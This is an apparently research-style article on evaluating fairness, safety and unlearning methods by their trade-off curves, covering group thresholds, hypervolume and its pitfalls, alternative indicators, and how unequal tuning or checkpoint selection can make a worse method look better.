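A threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second approves exactly the people with good past payments, so postprocessing reaches the same 80% accuracy as training with the constraint. Postprocessing fell short in the original example because the scores were reduced to a verdict too early. Woodworth and colleagues also show that postprocessing can fail even with numerical scores if the model is too restricted to use both features.

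Postprocessing also requires the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat groups differently, which may be illegal or impossible. Ignoring this requirement can make a comparison unfairly favor postprocessing. On an older income dataset, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 combinations of group thresholds on a logistic regression, and the resulting curve clearly dominated that of an in-processing method. But the in-processing method had no access to group membership when making decisions, so the two methods used different information as well as different models.

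Cruz and Hardt also tested only one fairness criterion. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) measured a lender's expected profit and the welfare of applicants instead of accuracy and error rates. In their example, thresholds on the Pareto front for accuracy and the gap in true-positive rates were often not on the front for profit and welfare. A developer who cares about profit and welfare would need to sweep the thresholds again with those metrics.

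### Later tests on images and text

Cruz and Hardt left images and text to future work. Several later studies tested group thresholds or similar corrections on such data, with mixed results.

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used thresholds for inferred groups to classify photographs of celebrities. The methods compared below all shared a base network and training process, which largely removes the problem of unequal base models. The gap here measures only the difference in true-positive rates between men and women.

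| Method | Accuracy, gender-dependent labels (%) | Gap, gender-dependent labels | Accuracy, inconsistent labels (%) | Gap, inconsistent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7 | 26.4 | 83.0 | 21.9 |
| Domain-independent training | 85.6 | 6.5 | 82.3 | 17.2 |
| OxonFair | 85.8 | 3.9 | 82.1 | 2.4 |

Domain-independent training is the strongest in-processing method in this comparison. OxonFair dominates it on the labels that depend on gender. On the inconsistently applied labels, OxonFair has a much smaller gap but is 0.2 points less accurate, so neither method dominates.

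OxonFair succeeds partly because it sets thresholds on held-out validation data. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, so its error rates on that data are zero for every group and an in-processing method has nothing to correct. Delaney and colleagues show the same problem with a decision tree that had no gap between groups on its training data but a gap of 8.8 points on test data.

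The text results depend more on the choice of guardrail metric. When optimised for accuracy, OxonFair had the highest accuracy (89.2%) and the smallest gap (2.4 points) of the methods tested on online comments mentioning different religions. But its F1 was 33.7%, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary model. If toxic comments are rare, a classifier can have high accuracy while missing many of them.

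*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, found that in-processing generally gave a better trade-off between equal false-positive rates and AUROC than FRAPPÉ, a postprocessing method. The researchers trained classifiers of toxic comments on the internal activity of PaLM 2 S, a language model. Before any correction, the false-positive rate for comments about Muslims was 2.24 times the rate for comments about Christians. FRAPPÉ trains a second model to correct the first one's predictions instead of setting group thresholds, and it does not need to know which group a comment concerns. The test therefore doesn't contradict the result for group thresholds.

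FRAPPÉ did better in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (2024), where its trade-offs were similar to those of an in-processing method with the same fairness penalty. Both methods trained a new final layer on features from the same image model, which made the comparison more equal.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give a more direct reason to doubt that group thresholds always suffice. They used a different criterion, demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups whether or not people would repay. On a dataset of faces, an in-processing method had a hypervolume of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for group thresholds on an ordinary model. Their own method trains the model so that more of its scores fall near the thresholds of the fairest classifier, then applies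 group thresholds. This improved average hypervolume on all four datasets, although the gain was small on one. The best starting model for postprocessing may therefore need special training.

Unequal base models also affect newer comparisons. In *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025), neural networks trained for fairness did worse than postprocessing on an income dataset. The paper attributes this to the base models, because even the best neural network was far less accurate than the gradient-boosting model used for postprocessing.

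Poorly tuned baselines can have a similar effect. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat it. The main exception was a combination of standard ways to vary the training images, which often improved both fairness and accuracy.

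### Applying the lessons to language models

Researchers comparing safety training methods can avoid unequal base models by applying every method to the same checkpoint. If one group trains a new model to refuse harmful requests and another group trains an older model, the new model may do better because it already understood the requests better. Neither matching the share of harmless requests answered nor subtracting each model's original safety score would remove that advantage.

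Researchers can also trace the full trade-off curve of a simple baseline, as Cruz and Hardt did with group thresholds. For refusal training, the baseline could be a classifier that screens for harmful requests before they reach the original model, because sweeping its threshold takes little compute. If a new training method's operating points all fall below that curve, its results on those metrics don't justify its extra complexity. It may still be worth using if it is harder to jailbreak or cheaper to run.

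Prompts are a less suitable baseline because their strength usually can't be adjusted. The Google researchers tried adding instructions such as a request to be as fair as possible, and each wording gave only one operating point. These prompts were generally less effective than the methods whose strength can be adjusted.

Unprocessing is much harder to apply to language models. A fairness method's classifier still gives every applicant a score, so evaluators can find out how accurate it would be without the constraint by setting a few new thresholds. Safety training can change what a language model writes in any situation, and usually no threshold can reverse those changes. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot work out how capable it would have been without the training. Developers who kept the original weights can test the starting model or mix the two sets of weights, but they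 need to train a control model to find out what the same amount of additional training would have achieved without the safety objective.

Some safety methods are easy to undo. Operators can remove a filter or set a steering coefficient to zero to restore the original model. They can then apply a competing filter or steering method to that model without retraining anything to make the starting points equal.

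A search as large as Cruz and Hardt's would also be difficult to run on large language models. Half of their training and evaluation jobs finished within about ten minutes on a single processor, and the whole study used 20,526 processor-hours. Training 1,000 versions of a large language model would take far more computation. Researchers may have to tune fewer methods, but they should tune the simple baseline as much as the new method. They also lack a theorem like Hardt and colleagues' to suggest that the baseline will be nearly optimal, so they have to test it.

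## Hypervolume and other single-number summaries of a curve

Sakata and Fukuchi used hypervolume to summarize each fairness method's whole trade-off curve in a single number. Such summaries are convenient when a study covers many methods and datasets, and they give a ranking even when two curves cross. But any such number depends on how much weight each part of the curve gets, and researchers often use a default weighting.

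### Computing hypervolume

Hypervolume is the area that a method's operating points dominate, measured from a reference point that marks the worst corner of the plot. Let the reference point r have guardrail value g_r and safety value s_r. Each operating point p that is better than r on both metrics forms a rectangle with r at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the area these rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once:

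H(P) = area of the union, over all p in P, of [g_r, g(p)] × [s_r, s(p)].

With three metrics the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. For two metrics, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Discard any point that is not better than r on both metrics.
2. Sort the rest from the highest guardrail value to the lowest, g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … ≥ gₙ, and set gₙ₊₁ = g_r.
3. For each i, find mᵢ, the highest safety value among the first i points, and add up the rectangles (gᵢ − gᵢ₊₁) × (mᵢ − s_r).

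Take the invented methods A, B and C, with the reference point at 50% of harmless requests answered and 0% of harmful requests refused. For A, the sum is

3 × 40 + 5 × 60 + 10 × 75 + 20 × 85 + 10 × 92 = 3,790.

B scores 3,440 and C scores 3,480. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) describes how the same approach works for more metrics, by cutting the volume into slices and solving a smaller problem for each.

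The top edge of the area is the staircase S(t) through a method's measured points. Dividing A's hypervolume of 3,790 by the width of 50 therefore gives its average refusal rate on harmful requests, 75.8%, for an operator who is equally likely to need any answer rate between 50% and 100%. (The refusal rate counts as zero above 98%, where A has no measured setting.) Few operators have needs spread so evenly, and about 69% of A's hypervolume comes from answer rates below 80%, which most chatbot companies would find intolerable.

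### What a larger hypervolume implies

If A dominates B, each of B's rectangles fits inside one of A's, so A's hypervolume is at least as large as B's. It is strictly larger if the reference point is worse than every operating point on both metrics. Guerreiro and colleagues note that only indicators based on hypervolume are known to have this strict property, which is a large part of hypervolume's appeal.

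A simple average can make a set of points look worse than a set it dominates. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) gives an example with two metrics on which lower is better. The dominating set averages 5 on both metrics, while the dominated set averages 4. The dominating set's average is worse because it also contains some poor points, which nobody would have to use.

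A larger hypervolume doesn't guarantee that a method is better at every operating point. A has a larger hypervolume than C, but C is the better choice at 95% answered. *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) cautions against relying on hypervolume when neither set dominates. Unfortunately, that is when people most want a single number, since the choice is already clear when one method dominates.

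### Moving the reference point

The order of A and C depends on choices that a paper may mention only in an appendix, if at all:

| How hypervolume is measured | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference at 50% answered | 3,790 | 3,440 | 3,480 |
| Reference at 90% answered | 420 | 340 | 460 |
| Reference at 70% answered, linear scale | 2,020 | 1,780 | 1,920 |
| Reference at 70% answered, logarithmic scale of refusals | 71.5 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
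| Reference at 50% answered, A measured at two settings only | 3,300 | 3,440 | 3,480 |

Moving the reference point from 50% to 90% answered puts C ahead of A, because it removes the stricter settings at which A is better. B stays behind A because A dominates it. When each of two methods scores higher from some reference point, as A and C do here, neither dominates the other.

Much smaller moves of the reference point can also reverse a ranking. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) compares two sets, P and Q, on metrics where lower is better. With the reference point at (11, 9), P has a hypervolume of 44 and Q has 40. With it at (10, 11), P has 48 and Q has 49.

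Researchers often start from the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each metric on the Pareto front. According to Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, the usual reference is the nadir point or somewhere slightly beyond it. The small extra distance matters because a point level with the reference on either metric forms a rectangle with no area. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) sets each coordinate to

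rᵢ = minᵢ − 0.1 × (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum cover every method's front. All the front points then count.

If the minimum and maximum instead come from the combined front of all the methods, the hypervolume can leave out points from weaker methods. The combined front of A, B and C has refusal rates on harmful requests from 50% to 92%, so the rule puts the reference at 45.8%. A's loosest setting refuses only 40%, so it adds nothing to A's hypervolume. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) notes that this problem persists when some algorithms are much worse than others, and uses random sampling to find a reference point instead.

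Under either version of the rule, the comparison of two methods also depends on which other methods are in the study. Suppose a study measures A and C only at their three loosest settings. The first version of the rule puts the reference at (89.2, 36.5), and C wins by 195 to 159. If the study adds a strict method with a single operating point at (60, 80), the reference moves to (56.2, 36) and A wins by 1,450 to 1,321, even though the measurements of A and C are unchanged.

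When both metrics are percentages, it is better to base the reference point on the worst performance the operator would accept, and to set it before seeing the results. For example, an operator who would never deploy a system that answers fewer than 90% of harmless requests should set the reference at 90% for that metric. Papers should at least report the reference point they used. Li and colleagues reviewed 95 software engineering studies and could not determine the reference point in 23 of the 48 that used hypervolume.

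### Linear and logarithmic scales

Changing the scale of an axis can reverse a ranking without changing which points dominate which. In the third and fourth rows of the table, the reference point is at 30% of harmless requests refused. On the usual linear scale, A leads by 2,020 to 1,920. If the horizontal axis shows the base-10 logarithm of the refusal rate, C leads by 73.0 to 71.5. On the linear scale, the step from 2% to 5% refused is 3 units wide and the step from 20% to 30% is 10. On the logarithmic scale, the widths are 0.40 and 0.18, so C's advantage at low refusal rates gets more weight.

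*Joint Entropy Search* describes hypervolume's underlying assumption that equal steps along an axis are equally valuable wherever they occur. A logarithmic scale may be sensible if halving the share of wrongly refused users is worth about the same at 20% as at 2%. A logarithmic scale fails for a method that refuses no harmless requests, because the axis would have to extend forever and the method's hypervolume would be infinite.

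Guerreiro and colleagues note that rescaling a metric does not affect the order of the methods, because it multiplies every area by the same factor. Converting percentages to fractions is therefore harmless. Karl and colleagues, however, list hypervolume among the indicators that may be biased by differences in scale, and recommend normalising every metric to run from 0 to 1. If the reference point is rescaled along with the metrics, normalising does not change the order. But researchers who normalise by the best and worst observed values and then put the reference point at (0, 0) have moved it to the nadir point, or close to it, which can change the order.

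### Unequal sweeps

The last row of the table shows the result of measuring A only at 95% and 90% answered. A's hypervolume falls to 3,300 and it ranks below B, even though the full sweep shows that A dominates B. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because A's two measured points do not dominate all five of B's. A's score falls because the calculation treats settings that nobody tried as if the method could not reach them.

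This problem most affects methods that need a lot of compute for each setting. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that raise an alarm if a conversation or an AI agent's task seems likely to fail. They measured how accurate the alarms were and how early they came. Some monitors needed a new training run for each operating point and had only 11, while others could produce many more. Baidya and colleagues therefore kept at most 11 points for each monitor, choosing the subset with the largest hypervolume.

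The cap removes most of the advantage of having more points, though the best 11 of a hundred candidates can still beat a set of exactly 11. Methods with the same number of points can also cover different ranges. If all of A's measured settings lay between 90% and 95% answered, where its best refusal rate is 75%, its hypervolume could not exceed (95 − 50) × 75 = 3,375. That is less than B's 3,440, however many settings the researchers tried. They need to sweep every method over the same range of the guardrail metric, or compare methods only where their ranges overlap.

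### Average gain over a shared range

One measure designed for overlapping ranges is the average vertical distance between two curves. If both methods have settings covering answer rates from a to b, the average gain of A over B is

G = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ₐᵇ [S_A(t) − S_B(t)] dt.

If A is measured only at 90% and 95%, it shares the range from 90% to 95% with B. A's staircase is at 60% there and B's is at 50%, so the gain is 10 percentage points and A is correctly ahead. This measure needs no reference point, and its unit is easy to understand.

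In their study of lending decisions, Gupta and colleagues report hypervolume alongside a version of this gain that is not divided by the width of the range. They compared fixed thresholds with rules that decide borderline cases partly at random. On one German credit dataset, with separate rules for each group, randomising raised the hypervolume on test data from 0.63 to 0.96 of its maximum. Hypervolume alone could not show how much of this increase came from fairer outcomes at the same profit, which the gain measures separately, and how much came from a wider range of available policies.

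The choice of range affects the average gain, just as it affects hypervolume. A's average gain over C is 5 points when the range is 60% to 98% of harmless requests answered, but −5 points when it is 90% to 98%. The shared range also leaves out operating points that only one method can reach. If one method can answer 98% of harmless requests and the other at most 90%, the comparison ignores the first method's results above 90%.

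### The epsilon indicator and dominance move

A different approach is to ask how much a method would have to improve to match its rival everywhere. The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that, added to both metrics at every operating point of A, would make A's points at least as good as all of C's:

ε(A, C) = max over q in P(C) of min over p in P(A) of max{ g(q) − g(p), s(q) − s(p) }.

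A would need 3 percentage points, since adding 3 to (95, 60) covers C's (98, 50). C would need 12, because it refuses only 80% of harmful requests at its strictest setting and A refuses 92%. A is therefore closer to dominating C than C is to dominating A. A value of zero or less means the first method already matches or beats the second everywhere, as A does with B.

Li and Yao object that the result depends on one point and one metric. C's 12 comes entirely from a setting that refuses 40% of harmless requests. In their ten-metric example, one system is better by 1 on nine metrics and the other by 1 on the tenth. The indicator is 1 in both directions, so it treats the systems as equal.

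Their alternative, dominance move, is the smallest total distance that one method's points must travel, counting changes in both metrics, to match or beat every point of the other. A needs 5 percentage points of movement, from (95, 60) to (98, 62). C needs 21, moving (90, 70) up by 5 and (80, 76) up by 16. Dominance move needs no reference point, and Li and Yao provide a fast exact algorithm for two metrics. But like the epsilon indicator, it treats a percentage point of one metric as equal to a percentage point of the other.

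### Weighted sums

A weighted sum states the trade-off between the metrics openly. For a weight w between 0 and 1, each operating point gets the score

w × s(p) + (1 − w) × g(p),

and each method is represented by its best point. Because the right weight is usually unknown, some researchers try many. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, did so for algorithms that learn to run systems such as power grids and supply chains within safety limits. They kept the algorithms on the Pareto front of reward and safety violations, scored them at 101 evenly spaced weights, and picked the one that won over the largest share. An algorithm called TRPOLag was on the front in seven of eight environments but won in only three.

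With A and C, the method that wins most often depends on how the researchers normalise the metrics. On the raw percentages, A wins for all weights above 0.28, or about 72% of them. Rescaling each metric to run from 0 at its worst observed value to 1 at its best lowers A's share to 66%. If the researchers include only the three loosest settings and rescale in the same way, A's share falls to 37%, because answer rates in those settings span only 8 points and rescaling stretches the small differences between them. Ramanujam and colleagues warn of the opposite effect in their own results, where normalising can shrink large differences in safety violations and so favour algorithms with high rewards.

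Weighted sums also miss some useful points. If A's third setting were at (90, 65), below the straight line between its neighbours, no weight would select it, although no other setting of A would dominate it. Karl and colleagues describe two alternatives that can select such points. The Tchebycheff method minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point that combines the best value of each metric. The epsilon-constraint method, which is unrelated to the epsilon indicator, optimises one metric and sets a limit on each of the others. With two metrics, this amounts to a matched comparison.

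### When the costs are known

An operator who knows what each kind of error costs has no need to summarise the whole curve. With β as in the speaker recognition evaluations (the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a miss, times the number of harmless requests per harmful one), the operator should choose the point with the lowest value of

(100 − s) + β × (100 − g).

If there are 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, and missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, β is 100 / 50 = 2. A's best setting is then (90, 75), with a weighted error of 25 + 2 × 10 = 45. C's lowest weighted error is 48, at (95, 62), and B's is 54. If a miss is only 25 times as bad, β is 4 and C is best, with 58 to A's 60. A and C tie at β = 2.6, so this operator should prefer A if a miss is more than about 38 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

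The costs can be hard to estimate, but an operator may only need to know whether the ratio is above or below 38. The share of harmful requests must come from real traffic, because test sets usually contain far more of them. Li and colleagues ask why researchers who know the weights would produce a whole set of trade-offs when they could optimise the weighted score directly.

### A fixed exchange rate

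Competitions need a ranking, so their organisers have to choose an exchange rate for everybody. In the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, about 1,100 teams tried to make a model that guesses ages from photographs forget some of the people in its training data. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the formula for the final score:

score = forgetting quality × (retained-data accuracy ratio) × (test accuracy ratio).

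Forgetting quality measures how hard it is to distinguish the model's outputs from those of models retrained without the deleted photographs. Each ratio is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by a retrained model's. The organisers handled computing time separately, by disqualifying methods that took more than about a fifth of the time needed to retrain.

Because the score is a product, a given percentage loss of accuracy can be offset by a fixed percentage gain in forgetting quality. A method that loses 10% of its accuracy on both datasets keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its score, so its forgetting quality must be 23% higher to make up for it. Suppose one method has a forgetting quality of 0.80 and both accuracy ratios at 0.9, and another has a forgetting quality of 0.65 and no loss of accuracy. The second scores higher, by 0.650 to 0.648. If the formula counted accuracy only once, the first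 would score higher, by 0.72 to 0.65.

The exchange rate visibly affected the real entries. The method with the best forgetting quality, which pruned 99% of the model's weights, also lost the most from the accuracy adjustment. Someone with a legal duty to delete the data might accept that loss, while a company that depends on accurate predictions might want a harsher penalty for lost accuracy than the competition's.

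### Why dominance fades with more metrics

Combining metrics becomes more tempting as their number grows, because dominance then settles fewer comparisons. Take two random points with k independent metrics and no ties. One of them must be better on the first metric. For that point to dominate, it must also win on each of the other k − 1 metrics, with a probability of one half each time. The chance that either point dominates the other is therefore

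(1/2)^(k − 1) = 2^(1 − k).

The chance that one point dominates the other is 50% for two metrics, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives the same formula and notes that the chance rises if the metrics are positively correlated and falls if they are negatively correlated. Changing a method's setting often improves safety metrics and worsens guardrail metrics, or the reverse, so dominance between single points can be rarer than the formula suggests. One point dominated the other in only five of the 25 pairs of points from A and B.

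A larger group of methods is more likely to contain a dominated one, but a few extra metrics offset this. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) shows that in a large collection of n random points, hardly any are dominated once the number of metrics is well above 2 log₂ n. For 16 methods with random scores, that threshold is eight metrics, where at most about one method is dominated on average. At 12 metrics, the average is below 0.06. Readers therefore learn very little from a paper's claim that its method is on the Pareto front for a dozen metrics, since a method with random scores would probably be there too.

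With a dozen metrics, hypervolume still produces a ranking, but it is much harder to compute exactly, and readers can't plot the region it measures. It usually makes more sense to choose two metrics for the trade-off curve and set pass-or-fail limits on the others, as the competition's organisers did with computing time.

### What to report with the number

A hypervolume is hard to interpret without the reference point, the reason for choosing it, the scale of each axis and the settings measured for each method. With two metrics, the operating points fit in a small table, which lets readers recalculate the hypervolume with their own reference point. Li and colleagues recommend also plotting the points when there are two or three metrics, which shows where the curves cross as well as the size of the overall difference that the hypervolume gives under the stated assumptions.

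Baidya and colleagues report most of this. They measure hypervolume from a fixed worst-case reference point, give 90% confidence intervals, plot the curves and add a second indicator based on each method's distance from the best front any method reached. They also report each monitor's highest accuracy, which can't be read from its hypervolume. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks for AI agents, their own monitor had a hypervolume of 0.896, against 0.846 for a monitor that prompts a large language model to estimate how likely the task is to fail. But the language model monitor's highest accuracy was 96.6%, against 94.3% for theirs. An operator who cares more about accurate alarms than early ones might choose the monitor with the smaller hypervolume.

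Researchers should therefore also give a matched comparison at the guardrail value that the intended use requires, which may take only a sentence. If a range of values would be acceptable, they should give the comparison at both ends, because the ranking of the methods can change within the range, as it does for A and C between 90% and 95% answered.

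## How selection and scaling make a worse method look better

A dominated method can come first in a results table even when every number in the table is accurate. Suppose a score f(g, s) goes up whenever the guardrail value g or the safety value s goes up and the other does not fall. Then

if p ≻ q, then f(p) > f(q).

A plain average, or any weighted sum with positive weights, rises when one measure improves and the others get no worse. If method A dominates method B, then for each setting of B, some setting of A scores higher, so A's best setting must outscore B's best. With perfect measurements, B can therefore come out ahead only if the table leaves out the settings of A that would beat it, the score ignores part of the difference between the methods, or the two scores start from different baselines. Random error can also produce false winners.

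### A tuned method against a default

Unequal tuning can easily produce the misleading pair of points from the invented table, B at (80, 78) and A at (95, 60). Suppose the researchers who developed B try all five of its settings and keep the one with the best average of the two metrics, which scores (80, 78). They run the older method A once, at its default setting, which scores (95, 60).

| Measure | B, tuned (80, 78) | A, default (95, 60) | A, matched to B (80, 85) |
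|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 78 | 60 | 85 |
| Plain average | 79 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 79.0 | 73.5 | 82.4 |

The plain average and the harmonic mean both include the guardrail metric, but they still rank B's tuned point above A's default. B's tuned average is higher than A's at three of A's five settings, so this result doesn't require an unusually bad default.

A worse method can look better even when nobody cheats. Researchers know their own method well and keep adjusting it until it works. Once it beats the older method, they have little reason to use more computing time improving the older one. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that unlearning settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another, so the settings from a rival's paper may be a poor choice for a new test, even though using them can seem fair.

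Tuning every method with equal effort helps a lot, even if the tuning is flawed in other ways. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes an experiment in which every model was tuned directly on its test data. This inflated each model's scores by nearly the same amount, so the rankings barely changed. Each method also needs enough tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms that learn by trial and error. On its continuous-control tasks, the best scores levelled off before the ranking of the algorithms settled. The paper suggests 25 to 50 tuning trials per algorithm as a compromise, down from the 200 in its full search.

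### The same learning rate for every method

Giving every method identical settings can make a comparison unfair, because a value that is mild for one method can be severe for another. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for making image-and-text models forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They scored each method by its average performance on the knowledge it was meant to keep minus its average on the knowledge it was meant to remove.

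Two of the methods were RMU and KL Min, which is gradient ascent with a KL penalty. On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU did clearly better when both used a learning rate of 0.00001, and KL Min seemed to have no effect. When both used 0.00005, KL Min did better by a wide margin. Most of the earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed used one set of training settings for every method, which here could have made either method look better, depending on the learning rate.

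Chew and colleagues then tuned each method separately, choosing settings on training examples and testing them on new ones. The table averages their six test scores, which cover three types of question, each asked with and without a picture.

| Method | LLaVA, kept knowledge | LLaVA, targeted knowledge | Qwen3-VL-8B, kept knowledge | Qwen3-VL-8B, targeted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.8 | 60.6 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
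| Gradient difference | 62.6 | 1.7 | 61.2 | 7.6 |
| KL Min | 57.6 | 23.6 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| RMU | 51.2 | 33.3 | 69.4 | 38.0 |

On LLaVA, KL Min's tuned operating point dominates RMU's. RMU had looked better when both methods shared a lower learning rate, because that excluded the settings at which KL Min works. On Qwen, KL Min removed almost nothing even after the search, possibly because the search missed its useful range.

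The ranking on LLaVA also depends on the type of question. On questions with a picture, RMU reduced the average for targeted knowledge to 2.3, compared with 26.1 for KL Min, and kept nearly as much other knowledge (39.4 compared with 41.7). RMU mostly broke the link between a picture and the model's knowledge of its subject, but the model could still answer many questions that named the subject in words. A developer who only wants to stop a model recognising people in photographs might therefore prefer RMU.

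Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. MANU, a newer method that removes selected neurons, had beaten it on an earlier benchmark but ranked sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. Tuning may not explain all of the change in ranking, because Chew and colleagues also tested on unseen examples and used knowledge from the models' original training instead of invented facts. Still, Wang and colleagues' results on text models also favoured gradient difference once each method had been tuned.

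### Choosing a checkpoint by different rules

Researchers can also distort a comparison by choosing one method's checkpoint for safety and the other's for capability. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how much the rule for choosing checkpoints matters. They studied fine-tuning, extra training on a particular task that can weaken a model's safety training even when the task is harmless. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. SafeLoRA modifies that addition to preserve the model's safety.

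Each method had 20 checkpoints for every combination of model and task. For LoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported the most accurate one. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the least harmful and the most accurate. In two of the 16 combinations, the results were:

| Checkpoint | Llama-8B, science accuracy (%) | Llama-8B, harmful responses (%) | Qwen-8B, maths accuracy (%) | Qwen-8B, harmful responses (%) |
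|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, most accurate | 74.07 | 3.62 | 76.80 | 7.03 |
| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 67.73 | 3.29 | 70.96 | 5.11 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.93 | 6.72 | 81.58 | 5.86 |

When the methods are compared at their least harmful checkpoints, SafeLoRA looks safer but less accurate than LoRA on both Llama and Qwen. When they are compared at their most accurate checkpoints, LoRA is both safer and more accurate on Llama, while SafeLoRA is both safer and more accurate on Qwen.

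SafeLoRA's small safety lead on Llama is therefore weak evidence. The lead is about six of the 1,840 safety prompts, and the table has no LoRA checkpoint chosen for low harmfulness, which might have matched it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues favour choosing checkpoints by capability because people usually choose which fine-tuned model to deploy that way. Even when both methods use this rule, the comparison is not matched, because their most accurate checkpoints differ by 4 or 5 points in accuracy.

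### Privacy defences at similar accuracy

A comparison of privacy defences at similar accuracy overturned the claims of several earlier papers. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. DP-SGD, a standard defence, limits each record's influence on training and adds random noise. More noise increases privacy but reduces accuracy. Other researchers have proposed heuristic defences, which offer no mathematical guarantee, and claimed that these balance privacy and accuracy better.

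Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five heuristic defences. None of the original evaluations had compared its defence with a version of DP-SGD that exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image test. Researchers typically used enough noise for DP-SGD to keep a moderate mathematical guarantee of privacy. The heuristic defences had no such guarantee, so Aerni and colleagues lowered the noise until DP-SGD's guarantee was meaningless. They also used newer training techniques to improve its accuracy. When DP-SGD and all five heuristic defences had at least 88% accuracy, DP-SGD gave better privacy than any of them.

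Besides matching accuracy, Aerni and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence and measured leakage for the most vulnerable records. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated this leakage by a factor of about ten. The stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the defences. Even so, the earlier papers had left out the version of DP-SGD that an operator who needs an accurate model would use.

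### Pass marks, caps and rounding

A score that treats different values as equal gives a weaker guarantee:

if p ≻ q, then f(p) ≥ f(q).

The dominating point never gets a lower value on such a score, but it can get the same one. Suppose a safety score gives full marks to any method that refuses at least 75% of harmful requests. A at (80, 85) refuses 85% and B at (80, 78) refuses 78%, so both get full marks, and a buyer may choose B because it is slightly cheaper.

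Ignoring part of a metric can also make a trade-off look like a clear win. A capability gate is a rule that rejects a method if its guardrail metric falls too far. Suppose the gate requires a method to answer at least 80% of harmless requests. Method B answers 80% of them and refuses 78% of harmful requests, while method A answers 90% and refuses 75%. Both pass, and B then appears to dominate because it refuses more harmful requests, although it also refuses twice as many harmless ones. Rounding can hide such differences too, since 86% and 94% both become 90% when rounded to the nearest ten. A test that is too easy can also hide them, as when most of Heyman and Vandeputte's steering methods scored close to the maximum at a coherence of 80.

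An average over many people can hide a serious failure for one of them. Aerni and colleagues imagine a defence that always reveals whether one person's record was in the training data and protects everyone else perfectly. In a test on 50,000 records, that one failure raises the share of training records identified by at most 0.002 percentage points. The defence would look the same as one that protects everybody after rounding to one decimal place.

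#### The pass marks in *CALIBURN*

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies pass marks to unlearning methods and prints the raw scores beside them. The paper presents a method for removing hazardous knowledge without training on examples of the knowledge to keep. It measures the remaining hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity, and general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam. A method passes on forgetting if it achieves more than 80% of RMU's reduction in hazardous knowledge, and on general knowledge if its MMLU score falls by no more than 15%.

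| Method | Biology test: hazardous (%) | Biology test: general (%) | Biology test: passes | Cybersecurity test: hazardous (%) | Cybersecurity test: general (%) | Cybersecurity test: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.70 | 58.10 | – | 44.00 | 58.10 | – |
| RMU | 31.89 | 57.18 | both | 26.93 | 57.81 | both |
| CALIBURN | 28.36 | 51.37 | both | 28.69 | 53.01 | both |
| SimNPO | 27.10 | 47.37 | forgetting only | 34.22 | 54.25 | general only |

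RMU and CALIBURN both pass every check, but RMU dominates CALIBURN on cybersecurity. Neither dominates on biology, where CALIBURN removes more hazardous knowledge but also loses more general knowledge. Yang and colleagues' own overall score ranks RMU above CALIBURN on both tests, and they treat RMU as an upper bound for preserving general knowledge because it trains on data the model should retain.

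The results also depend on where the limit on general-knowledge loss is set. On biology, CALIBURN loses 11.6% of the original general-knowledge score and SimNPO loses 18.5%, so only CALIBURN passes with a 15% limit. Both would pass at 20%. At 10%, both would fail, and no method in the comparison that trains without retain data would pass both tests.

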